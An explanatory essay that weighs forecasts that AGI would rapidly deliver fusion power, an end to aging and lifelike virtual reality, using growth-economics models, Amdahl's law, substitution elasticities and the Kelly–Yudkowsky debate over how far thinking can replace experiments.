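# Would AGI quickly bring fusion power, an end to aging and perfect virtual reality?

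## What is claimed, and what do the claims mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Some forecasters expect such machines to bring fusion power, an end to aging and lifelike virtual reality within a few years. Others reply that the pace of progress depends mostly on experiments, construction and the human body, and much less on better reasoning.

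*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario of very fast progress. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over AI research and design ever better successors. The first superintelligence arrives in April 2028. In 2029, less than two years later, robots, fusion power, quantum computers and cures for many diseases become commonplace.

The scenario's entry for February 2028 acknowledges that building factories takes more than thinking. The bottleneck, meaning the input or step that limits the pace of the whole, is physical: someone has to buy and assemble equipment, then produce and ship the robots. The scenario's solution is to convert existing industry. American plants build about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. Superintelligent assistants also help the American drug regulator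 handle new cures at unprecedented speed. The 2029 passage covers fusion in two words, without explaining how it gets built, what kind of reactor it is or how many exist.

Those two words call for some caution because they come from the more hopeful of the scenario's two endings. Progress has also been slower than predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, put measured progress at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained that the team gave up some likelihood for detail because a specific story is worth working through even when a given part of it is improbable. Slower AI progress postpones the starting point but doesn't settle whether fusion would follow superintelligence after two years or thirty.

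### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is a more careful optimist. He dislikes the term AGI, and in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) he wrote of "powerful AI" instead. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to engineering. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote employee can and work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, order materials, and tell people which experiments to run. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate problems or in teams. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

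One copy of this system would fall somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. Much of the system's power would come from the number of copies and their speed. *AI 2027* assumes a similar number and speed (almost a million AI researchers at 40 times human speed), but makes each of them vastly smarter than any human. Amodei also thinks that powerful AI will probably help to create still more powerful AI, but he expects the extra intelligence to matter less and less because other things will be in short supply.

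Amodei rejects two extreme views of what such a population could do. One is that superior intelligence would build on itself and solve every scientific and engineering problem within seconds or days. He objects that even geniuses need time to build hardware and run experiments. The other is that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that better minds would add very little. He finds this just as implausible, since he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress, especially if they can act on the world as well as analyse it. His guess for biology is 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

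### What thinking can speed up

Amodei borrows an idea from economics to find a position between the extremes. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds when everything else stays the same. More pilots, for example, add little to an air force that has run out of planes. Similarly, Amodei's "returns to intelligence" are how much faster or better a task gets done when someone applies more or better thinking to it and all else stays the same. The returns are high for a proof in pure mathematics, because the work is nearly all thought. They are much lower for a study that must follow patients for five years, because a clever designer may choose a better drug to study but still has to wait five years for the results.

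Amodei names five factors that can hold a project back once intelligence is plentiful.

The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own rate, so an experiment on mice can take months no matter who designs it. Experiments also tend to be serial steps, meaning that each one needs the result of an earlier one before it can start. A chain of serial steps sets a minimum time for the whole project, and running more laboratories in parallel does not reduce it.

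Another factor is the need for data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. Amodei is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by speeding up construction of a bigger accelerator.

Another limit is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is worthless. A standard example is the motion of three bodies under one another's gravity, which even an extremely powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.

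Constraints from humans include laws, habits and the behavior of governments. For instance, the law requires clinical trials before a drug goes on sale, and an AI that respects the law has to wait for them. Amodei also mentions nuclear power and supersonic flight. Both work technically, but he thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held them back.

Physical laws are the last item and the only absolute one. No amount of reasoning will send a signal faster than light.

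The other four factors can become less limiting with time. AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, build a bigger particle accelerator, improve the system of clinical trials, or help to set up new jurisdictions with less paperwork. Amodei therefore pictures the other factors holding AI back heavily at first, with AI increasingly finding ways around them later. He sees the key question as how fast that happens and in what order.

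This makes his position harder to refute, and also less definite. Pointing to a five-year trial doesn't refute it, because he expects better ways of testing to emerge. But the ways around a bottleneck have bottlenecks of their own. Someone has to build the accelerator, and researchers have to show that results from a dish of cells hold true in people. The obvious way to show this is to compare those results with the slow trials they are supposed to replace.

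### What would count as success

The dispute is partly about what the terms mean. "Fusion" and "curing aging" can each refer to several achievements, some much harder than others, so a forecast can be right about the easiest one but wrong about the others.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the sun. The most modest goal is a net-energy experiment, in which the fuel gives off more fusion energy than the heating put into it. Physicists call the ratio of the two the gain, or Q, so the goal is a Q above 1. Because Q leaves out the energy lost before it reaches the fuel, an experiment can achieve this while the building around it draws far more electricity than it could return. A first power plant must also run its own equipment, send surplus electricity to the grid, and keep operating for months at a time. Cheap power at scale requires a whole industry,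 with many plants, suppliers and trained crews, selling electricity at a price that buyers prefer to the alternatives.

A claim that fusion power will be commonplace in 2029 must mean at least several working plants, and more naturally means a whole industry. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is vaguer. The Week's *The god in the machine* reports his confident prediction that AI will "unlock" nuclear fusion, which could mean anything from a good reactor design to a world that runs on reactors. Demis Hassabis, who started the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, promises less. Ta Nea's *Demis Hassabis για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of a podcast interview, reports that he expects AI to discover new materials that would help with energy, through fusion or solar power, but materials are only part of what a fusion reactor needs.

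People can be optimistic about AI without being optimistic about fusion. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, a researcher at Google, has forecast for decades that computing will bring radical change. But in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he expects renewable sources to meet all human energy needs by the early 2030s, and his main example is sunlight.

Aging appears in statistics as a rising risk of death. An adult's yearly risk doubles about every eight years, a pattern called the Gompertz law, so an 80-year-old's risk is roughly 75 times a 30-year-old's. A treatment that slowed aging could lengthen the doubling time. If the risk doubled only every sixteen years from age 30, it would be about nine times as high at 80 as at 30. People would still grow old and die, but later. Fully reversing aging would return an old body to a younger state and lower its risk of death to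 that of a young adult.

Longevity escape velocity, a favorite term of Kurzweil's, is the point at which medicine adds more than one year to remaining life expectancy each calendar year. It describes the pace of research and doesn't require any single treatment that stops aging. A patient could reach it while still growing older, as long as the next decade's medicine arrived in time. If research stalled, the patient's remaining life expectancy would start to fall again.

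In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, an extract from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) expects the most diligent and informed people to reach escape velocity around 2030. He thinks medical robots in the bloodstream will let people largely overcome disease and aging by the end of the 2030s. His summary of the book gives a wider window for escape velocity, 2029 to 2035, and equates solving aging with a risk of death that no longer rises with age. That is the break-even point, because someone whose yearly risk stays flat can expect as many more years of life at each birthday as at the one before. Amodei is more guarded, forecasting a lifespan of about 150 first and then perhaps escape velocity, though biology may not allow it.

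How much faster medicine would have to move depends on today's pace, and the figures disagree. According to Kurzweil's summary, a diligent person already gets back as much as four months a year from scientific progress, so the pace would have to triple. MindBlog (2024), reposting a forecast with the same 2029–2035 window, puts the gain for the average American or Briton at six to seven weeks a year, which would require a roughly eightfold increase. Kurzweil's restriction to diligent people therefore matters a good deal, but it is easily lost. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), for example, presents the book's claim as one about humans in general by 2030.

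Claims about virtual reality range from convincing sight and sound to an experience that serves all the senses. Convincing sight and sound would come from glasses or a headset whose images and sounds the wearer could not tell from real ones. Serving all the senses is much harder because it adds touch, taste, smell, warmth and balance. In *Ray Kurzweil*, an undated interview, Kurzweil remarks that a virtual café might frustrate visitors who cannot eat there.

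Direct input to the brain would bypass the eyes and skin. It needs a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from nerve cells, writes signals into them, or both. *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) gives an early description, in which microscopic robots block the signals from a person's senses and supply those that the brain would receive in the virtual place. Direct input is more a method than a degree of realism, but it may be the only practical way to give someone the taste of a meal that does not exist or the feeling of falling while lying in bed. In the interview, Kurzweil promises shared environments for all the senses, with robots inside the body, by 2030, but in his 2024 summary such robots enter the brain in the late 2030s.

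### How far apart the two sides are

Kurzweil's dates for larger events have moved less. He kept to 2045 for the Singularity, his word for the merging of human minds with far more powerful artificial ones, in a conversation with Science Friday about the book. His record on health is weaker. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a skeptical book chapter with the same title as Amodei's essay, reports that in 2009 he expected technology to be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. This does not seem to have happened. The miss is a reason to distrust his dates, but it is weaker evidence about what AGI could do for aging, because nobody had AGI to apply to the problem.

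Hassabis expects a longer gap between AGI and its results. In February 2026 he spoke of a new golden age of discovery in 10 to 15 years. According to a profile published later that year, Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he thought at the time that AGI was three to five years away and has since shortened that to two or three. His February estimates imply a gap of roughly five to twelve years between AGI and the golden age, which is close to the period Amodei expects and several times longer than the one in *AI 2027*.

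The skeptics can accept that AI will have good ideas, but they doubt that ideas can replace tests. The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that they can "thinkism". *We Are the Borg*, The American Scholar's review of Kurzweil's book, observes that food takes a certain time to grow no matter how quickly farmers share information. Similarly, a drug that looks excellent on a computer still has to be tested in living creatures.

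Kurzweil expects that by the end of the 2020s, biological simulators will produce in hours some of the key evidence on drug safety and effectiveness that clinical trials take years to produce. He concedes that a simulation might miss something and make a dangerous drug look safe. His forecast therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can build a simulator accurate enough to replace experiments on people without first running a great many of them to check it.

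## How much faster would research go if thinking were almost free?

One way to estimate what AGI would do for technology is to count researchers. More researchers generally make more discoveries, so a vast population of AI researchers ought to make a great many. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) base a calculation on this idea in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They call such a large and sustained rise in the rate of progress a technology explosion.

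### A century of progress in a decade

The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, by multiplying two trends as they stood in early 2025. Companies were expanding the computing power that runs AI systems 2.5-fold a year, and better software and models let each unit of computing power do about ten times as much work as the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the result as 600 times faster than the growth of human effort, comparing 2,400 percent a year with 4 percent. Measured in doublings, the gap is smaller but still huge, because AI effort would double about 80 times in the time human effort took to double once.

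Fast growth in AI research effort changes little at first because it starts from a tiny base. The turning point comes when AI research effort matches the effort of all human researchers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse consider two scenarios for the decade after that.

In the conservative scenario, an electricity shortage has stopped companies from training larger models, and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. Better algorithms still multiply research effort 10,000-fold over the decade, and additional computers multiply it another 1,000-fold. Together they increase it ten-million-fold, or fivefold every year. In the aggressive scenario, training runs keep growing and AI systems rapidly improve their own software. Research effort then rises 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

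To turn effort into progress, they use an equation from growth economics called an idea production function:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant that sets the scale. Economists usually measure A by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and equipment. The two exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

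The exponent λ accounts for the "stepping on toes" effect, in which people who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for "fishing out", in which researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more effort. Between 1930 and 2020, the effective number of researchers in the world rose roughly 20-fold while the rate of progress stayed about the same. With β at 2.4, each time the technology level doubles, the world needs about nine times as many researchers to keep progress at the same rate.

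If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, the equation settles at technological growth of 1.25 percent a year. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires ten times that rate. Research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40 percent a year, or about 29-fold over ten years, to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Together, the two increases multiply research effort by about 620. MacAskill and Moorhouse also solved the equation numerically and found that effort must double roughly every year, or grow about 1,000-fold over the decade. Even their conservative scenario exceeds this by a wide margin, and they calculate that it would produce more than 300 years of progress in ten.

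Research also takes equipment, manual work and waiting, which the equation so far leaves out. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore split research effort into thinking and physical inputs. They give thinking a weight of 0.7 because labor makes up about 70 percent of American research spending. If physical inputs don't grow at all, the initial jump in thinking has to be 3.7 times larger, and thinking then has to grow about 43 percent faster each year. To allow for this, they raise the required increase in thinking another tenfold, to 10,000-fold. Their formula gives about 19,000-fold when applied to the whole 1,000-fold rise, but the difference hardly matters next to ten million.

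A slip elsewhere in the paper has a larger effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this requirement with the conservative scenario, which they describe as a ten-billion-fold rise in AI research capability, but their table gives ten million. With the table's figure, the margin is about a thousandfold instead of a millionfold, which is still ample if the equation is right.

They offer three reasons why physical limits would not cancel the result. First, overall progress is an average, so it can rise sharply even if some fields make no progress. Second, abundant thinking would make experiments far more productive, because it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human labor on designing the most useful ones. Third, an AI researcher could do things no human can, such as spend the equivalent of a million years studying a branch of mathematics that is five years old, or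 master many fields and carry ideas between them.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much depends on the shape of the equation. They suppose that AI researchers first do all the work that can be done in parallel, until almost nothing remains except experiments that must follow one another. To represent this, they let progress rise with the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same fixed amount. Ten million times the effort then gives growth of 19.6 percent a year, above the 15 percent that would count as a tenfold speed-up. This version ignores fishing out, the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially once they include it.

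### When experiments set the pace

Computer engineers have a simple rule for this kind of problem. In the 1960s Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that several processors can share, and the rest takes as long as before. For a research project, Amdahl's law reads:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's time spent thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking gets. Suppose a ten-year project is half thinking, and AI thinks 1,000 times faster than people. The five years of thinking shrink to about two days, but the five years of experiments remain, so the project goes only about twice as fast. If thinking took up 90 percent of the time, one year of experiments would remain and the project would go about ten times as fast.

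If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time, speeding up only the thinking can make the project at most 1/(1 − p) times faster. A tenfold gain therefore requires thinking to take up at least nine-tenths of the original time, unless the physical work speeds up too.

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues apply the same reasoning to biomedical research. They imagine a three-year project, about the length of a doctorate, with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for cells to grow or a disease to develop, which nobody can speed up. Thinking 100 times faster cuts the project from 36 months to about 12, a threefold gain. If robots also do the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months,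 a tenfold gain.

Hebenstreit and colleagues took the speeds of 100 and 25 from the upper range of 20 figures they collected from 16 publications. In one case, an AI system took eight minutes to write the sort of encyclopedia article that takes a human editor 10 to 40 hours. In another, an automated chemistry laboratory ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times the manual rate. They warn that such figures often describe single tasks under ideal conditions. Many of the laboratory gains also come from running samples in parallel around the clock, which produces more results per week but doesn't necessarily reduce the time needed for experiments that must be done in sequence.

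The split between 24 and 12 months is an assumption, and probably a generous one, because it counts everything outside the laboratory as thinking, including ethics approval and publication. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. In one study peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a paper in each round. Most of that time is waiting. If three of the 24 months were delays like these that AI could not shorten, the best case would fall from a tenfold gain to about five and a half.

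Hebenstreit and colleagues also interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI could greatly speed up the design and running of experiments. They thought large gains were plausible in writing, reviewing and publishing papers. The sample is small, and the researchers may have been thinking more of the tools they knew in 2025 than of AGI.

The project also assumes that people hardly need to check the AI's work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the human effort of specifying tasks for AI and verifying the results, and counts physical delays, such as clinical trials, as additional.

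Amdahl's law applies only to a fixed list of experiments, but a better thinker might choose a different list. In the ten-year project that is half thinking, AI could still achieve a tenfold speed-up if it also cut the five years of experiments to one.

Parallel work can speed up research. Ten year-long tests of ten different materials take only a year if ten laboratories run them at once. But extra laboratories don't help with steps that must be done one after another. Engineers call the longest chain of such steps in a project the critical path. Better thinking can shorten it by removing steps or finding quicker ways to do them.

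### How far can thinking replace experiments?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose laboratory time becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to thinking. If research teams respond by using 0.5 percent more thinking per hour of laboratory time, σ is 0.5. When σ is high, teams can easily replace experiments with thinking. At zero, each experiment needs a fixed amount of thinking and any more is useless.

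A standard formula with a constant elasticity and equal weights is:

R = (½ T^r + ½ P^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

T is thinking, P is physical inputs such as laboratories and test reactors, and R is the resulting research effort. All three equal 1 today. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so T^r shrinks toward zero as thinking grows. With unlimited thinking and no growth in physical inputs, only the P term remains, and R cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

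| Elasticity | Research effort with 1,000 times the thinking | With 10 million times the thinking | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 128 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | 3,162 | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking. At 0.8, unlimited thought multiplies research effort by 16. Progress would speed up by less than that, because researchers would duplicate work and new ideas would get harder to find. At an elasticity of 1, there is no upper limit on how much more thought can multiply research effort.

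MacAskill and Moorhouse assume an elasticity of exactly 1 when they allow for experiments. Economists often choose this value because it simplifies the mathematics, but here it determines the result. A century of progress in a decade would need a roughly 1,000-fold rise in research effort. With equal weights and fixed physical inputs, more thinking can achieve that only if the elasticity is above about 0.91. Their own weights, 0.7 for thinking and 0.3 for physical inputs, lower the threshold to about 0.85. Below it, physical inputs have to grow too. Ten times as many laboratories, test reactors and technicians would raise a 16-fold ceiling to 160-fold, which is why robots that build more robots and factories matter so much to this argument.

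The elasticity in this formula already accounts for cleverer experiments. It is high if researchers can use thinking to replace physical work, for example by designing one experiment that teaches them what used to take a hundred, and low if every promising idea eventually needs its own test.

Nobody seems to have measured this for fusion or medicine, so the nearest figures come from other fields. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites an estimate of 0.7 for workers and machines in American manufacturing. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) cites a newer estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for labor and capital. Both are well below the threshold, but they describe the production of goods. A scientist without a laboratory may be better off than a factory worker without a machine, because the scientist can at least reanalyze old data.

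Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, come closer to an answer by studying AI research itself, where the experiments are trial runs on computers. They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so they could measure how strongly the companies shifted from staff to computing. Their first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which means researchers and computing can easily replace each other.

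However, the best models also grew enormously, which made near-full-size experiments much more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many of these experiments a company could afford, instead of measuring its raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a value of zero would mean that more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

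They do not claim to know which version is right, and their data can't show it. No company publishes how much computing it uses for research, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The companies were also choosing among human researchers, and nobody has seen how the trade-off changes when thinking becomes a million times more abundant. Still, an elasticity of 1 looks optimistic for fusion or medicine when the evidence can't establish it even for a field whose experiments run entirely on computers.

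### Weak links

Charles Jones and other economists extend the argument from two inputs to an economy made up of many tasks. They call tasks "weak links" when each is essential and none can easily make up for another. Jones and Tonetti show that if an economy could do every task but one in infinite amounts, the remaining task would still limit its output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

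Jones and Tonetti looked for this pattern in American data. They calculate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. On this reading, most growth comes from automating new tasks, and improving machines at their existing tasks adds little.

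Their projections differ widely. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate the way the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. They label the draft preliminary and call one of their measurements "heroic" because they relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each year.

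These dates are a poor guide to a world that already has AGI, because they depend on people continuing to do a slowly shrinking list of tasks, whereas AGI by definition can do almost all of the intellectual ones. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it assumes earlier automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise models AI research as a set of complementary tasks, but assumes that the share only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. An earlier paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) allowed that bottlenecks may hold growth back, but also that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

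The point about physical tasks still holds. AGI could decide which matrix to invert, but it could not know the result of a measurement that nobody has made.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research organization Epoch AI estimate that research and development accounted for only about 20 percent of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of know-how. They therefore expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy rather than by speeding up research.

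This argument is about economic value, so it doesn't directly limit how fast AGI could develop a particular technology. For example, more equipment per worker can make a country much richer without producing a treatment for aging. But Erdil and Barnett also argue that even after AI takes over research, it would accelerate science mainly through other work, such as building the facilities that experiments need. That fits the formula above, in which more physical inputs raise the ceiling. They still think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow at least ten times faster than today.

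Their evidence that research is hard to automate is less convincing here. They judged that a medical scientist could do only 6 of 14 typical tasks by abstract reasoning alone. The other 8 include some that clearly involve hands and equipment, such as operating an electron microscope, but also planning and directing studies of disease, which AGI could largely do.

### What a soaring average leaves out

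Progress has already become uneven in the way MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) writes from Los Alamos National Laboratory that mathematics is moving fastest, because a computer can propose an answer, test it and try again entirely in software. One table maintained jointly by mathematicians lists the largest known networks of a certain type for 126 combinations of two properties. Between January 1 and October 7, 2026, contributors replaced records 192 times, in 80 of the 126 entries. DeBardeleben cautions that the table's history is incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was responsible.

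In the same month, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. Mathematicians now have to check and absorb the results, which has become the slow part. In the laboratory sciences, DeBardeleben expects the main bottlenecks to be choosing what to test, getting access to instruments, establishing what the evidence supports and deciding who is responsible for the resulting decisions. He admits that capable AI should make choosing and checking easier too. But it can't add hours on a particle accelerator or repeat a missed observation.

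MacAskill and Moorhouse can accept nearly all of this, since their claim is about average progress across fields. They write that a century of progress could happen in a decade even with none in medicine or high-energy particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. They also expect abundant thinking to bring dramatic progress in many experimental fields, though slow or expensive experiments would make it less explosive in areas such as drug development.

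Even the average is less certain than it seems. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive. Farming employed a large part of the American workforce in 1900 and now produces less than 1 percent of national output, because people didn't buy much more food as it became cheaper. If software and mathematics became nearly free, they too might count for less in the total and slower fields for more, which is similar to the weak-links argument.

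Because the Forethought calculation gives an average across fields, someone could accept all of it and still expect no fusion plant and no cure for aging within the decade. Aging research is in the slow group because it depends on trials in people. Much of fusion research is design work that computers can do, but the designs need tests in real machines. In virtual reality, better images and sounds depend heavily on computing, but sending signals directly into the brain raises many of the same problems as medicine.

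Progress in other fields would help all three by supplying better instruments, materials and robots, but an average across fields can't show by how much. Suppose one of the three needed thirty more years at today's pace, with half of that time spent thinking. If the thinking took almost no time, fifteen years of physical work would remain. Finishing in three years would also require doing that work five times faster, and whether that is likely depends on the specific work that fusion, aging or virtual reality requires.

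## How much can be found out without new experiments?

How much AGI could speed up research depends heavily on how many experiments it could skip. Two essays from 2008 give nearly opposite answers.

### Thinkism and the falling apple

In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his website The Technium, Kevin Kelly uses the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He supposes that a smarter-than-human AI appears on February 12, 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says "not much" happens the next day. He is replying to believers in the Singularity, some of whom expected such an AI to work out within hours how artificial proteins fold. It would then order proteins by email from a dozen laboratories and receive them two days later. The proteins would assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines.

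Kelly thinks this story confuses intelligence with work. An AI could read every paper about the human body and still not know how cells age, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. It also couldn't come up with working fusion in a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments. He expects that simulated cells will one day run much faster than real cells live, but someone would still have to test each simulation against real cells, which grow at their own speed.

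Kelly accepts that a superintelligence would speed up science, perhaps by a lot, which makes his claim hard to apply to forecasts measured in years. Almost nobody expects fusion in a day, and he doesn't estimate how many experiments fusion or longer life would take. In a later essay on The Technium, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he repeats that thinking may be only a small part of science, but doesn't measure how small. He adds that experiments often give contradictory results, which then require more experiments. He also assumes that scientists have already learned most of what they can from their existing data.

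Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about superintelligence, rejects this assumption in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average person has an IQ of 140, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that delivers one bit of information per second. The flickering stops after a month and a half, leaving about four million bits, which seem to form a picture. The next picture comes ten years later. By then scientists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, and the new picture supports the one in which the objects shown occupy five-dimensional space. The third picture forces them to revise their laws of motion, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. The senders, who turn out to be slow and not very bright, stand for humanity, and the people of Earth stand for a fast AI.

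Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's older theory more likely.

Yudkowsky's argument relies on how many possibilities data can rule out. One bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of those remaining, weighted by probability. Ten bits can therefore reduce them about a thousandfold, and four million bits by a factor with more than a million digits. The basic equations of physics fit on a page or two, so by this measure a short video contains far more information than anyone would need to identify them. To get close to the limit, a reasoner would have to consider every hypothesis that a computer program can express, give simpler ones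 more weight, and update them all after each bit. This ideal procedure, called Solomonoff induction, requires infinite computing power, and Yudkowsky uses it only to show how far people are from the limit.

But most of the bits in a video have nothing to do with the question. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal agrees that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames. Two views of a slightly rotated apple might reveal that it is a solid, three-dimensional object, and a few more frames would show that it falls with constant acceleration. After that, each frame mostly repeats what the earlier ones showed.

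Gravity between everyday objects is also far too weak for a webcam to detect. Newton's law gives a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton between two 100-gram apples half a meter apart. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. In ten seconds, if nothing else disturbed them, each apple would move roughly a nanometer toward the other, tens of thousands of times less than the width of a hair. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of a slip in dividing by the apple's mass, but neither movement would be visible on a webcam.) The camera shows two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which on its face is evidence against the idea that masses attract.

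To explain the fall by Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple lies out of view. Simpler explanations would fit just as well, such as that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship or that the ground might pull on everything equally. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, but he needed heavy metal balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts. Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's takes even finer measurements, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. Finally, titotal reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass were made with two graphics programs, neither of which included general relativity.

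Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be one hypothesis among several, and titotal mainly argues that the AI would have no good reason to believe it. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later discussion page, summarizes the story's claim more modestly, saying that the AI could discover constant acceleration from a frame or two, and titotal nearly grants this. But an engineer who wants to build a reactor has to know which hypothesis is true, and that requires the right kind of observations.

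A real AGI would also start with much more than the one with the webcam. It would have the whole scientific literature, so it wouldn't need to rediscover gravity.

### When an experiment is a calculation

Physicists already know the basic laws of everyday matter. Paul Dirac, a founder of quantum mechanics, wrote in *Quantum Mechanics of Many-Electron Systems* (1929) that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known and the only remaining difficulty was solving the equations. These laws, together with the measured properties of atomic nuclei, describe the steel in a reactor wall and the molecules in a living cell.

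This gives optimists a better argument than the falling apple does. If the equations determine how an alloy cracks or how a drug binds to a protein, or at least the probability of each outcome, then a big enough computer could work out the result without a test. An experiment is then a substitute for a calculation that is too large to run. AGI could make many more of these calculations feasible by finding better methods and designing better computers.

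Some calculations, though, are so large that no conceivable computer could do them exactly. An electron has a property called spin that, when measured, is either up or down. Two electrons have four possible combinations, three have eight, and each extra electron doubles the total. Quantum mechanics describes the whole group with one number for every combination. For 50 such particles that makes about a million billion numbers, which a very large data center could store. For 300 particles it makes

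2^300 ≈ 2 × 10^90

numbers. The visible universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even a computer that stored one number on every atom would need twenty billion universes. Better hardware barely helps, since a computer with a thousand times the memory can handle only ten more particles. A small protein such as insulin has about three thousand electrons, and each of them has a position as well as a spin.

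A quantum computer could avoid the storage problem because its parts obey quantum mechanics. If they worked without errors, 300 of them could hold the state of 300 particles. AGI might well help to build such a computer. But each run would end with a measurement that gives 300 yes-or-no answers, not the full list of 2^300 numbers. Computer scientists expect some problems, such as finding the lowest-energy state of an arbitrary material, to remain hard even for quantum computers.

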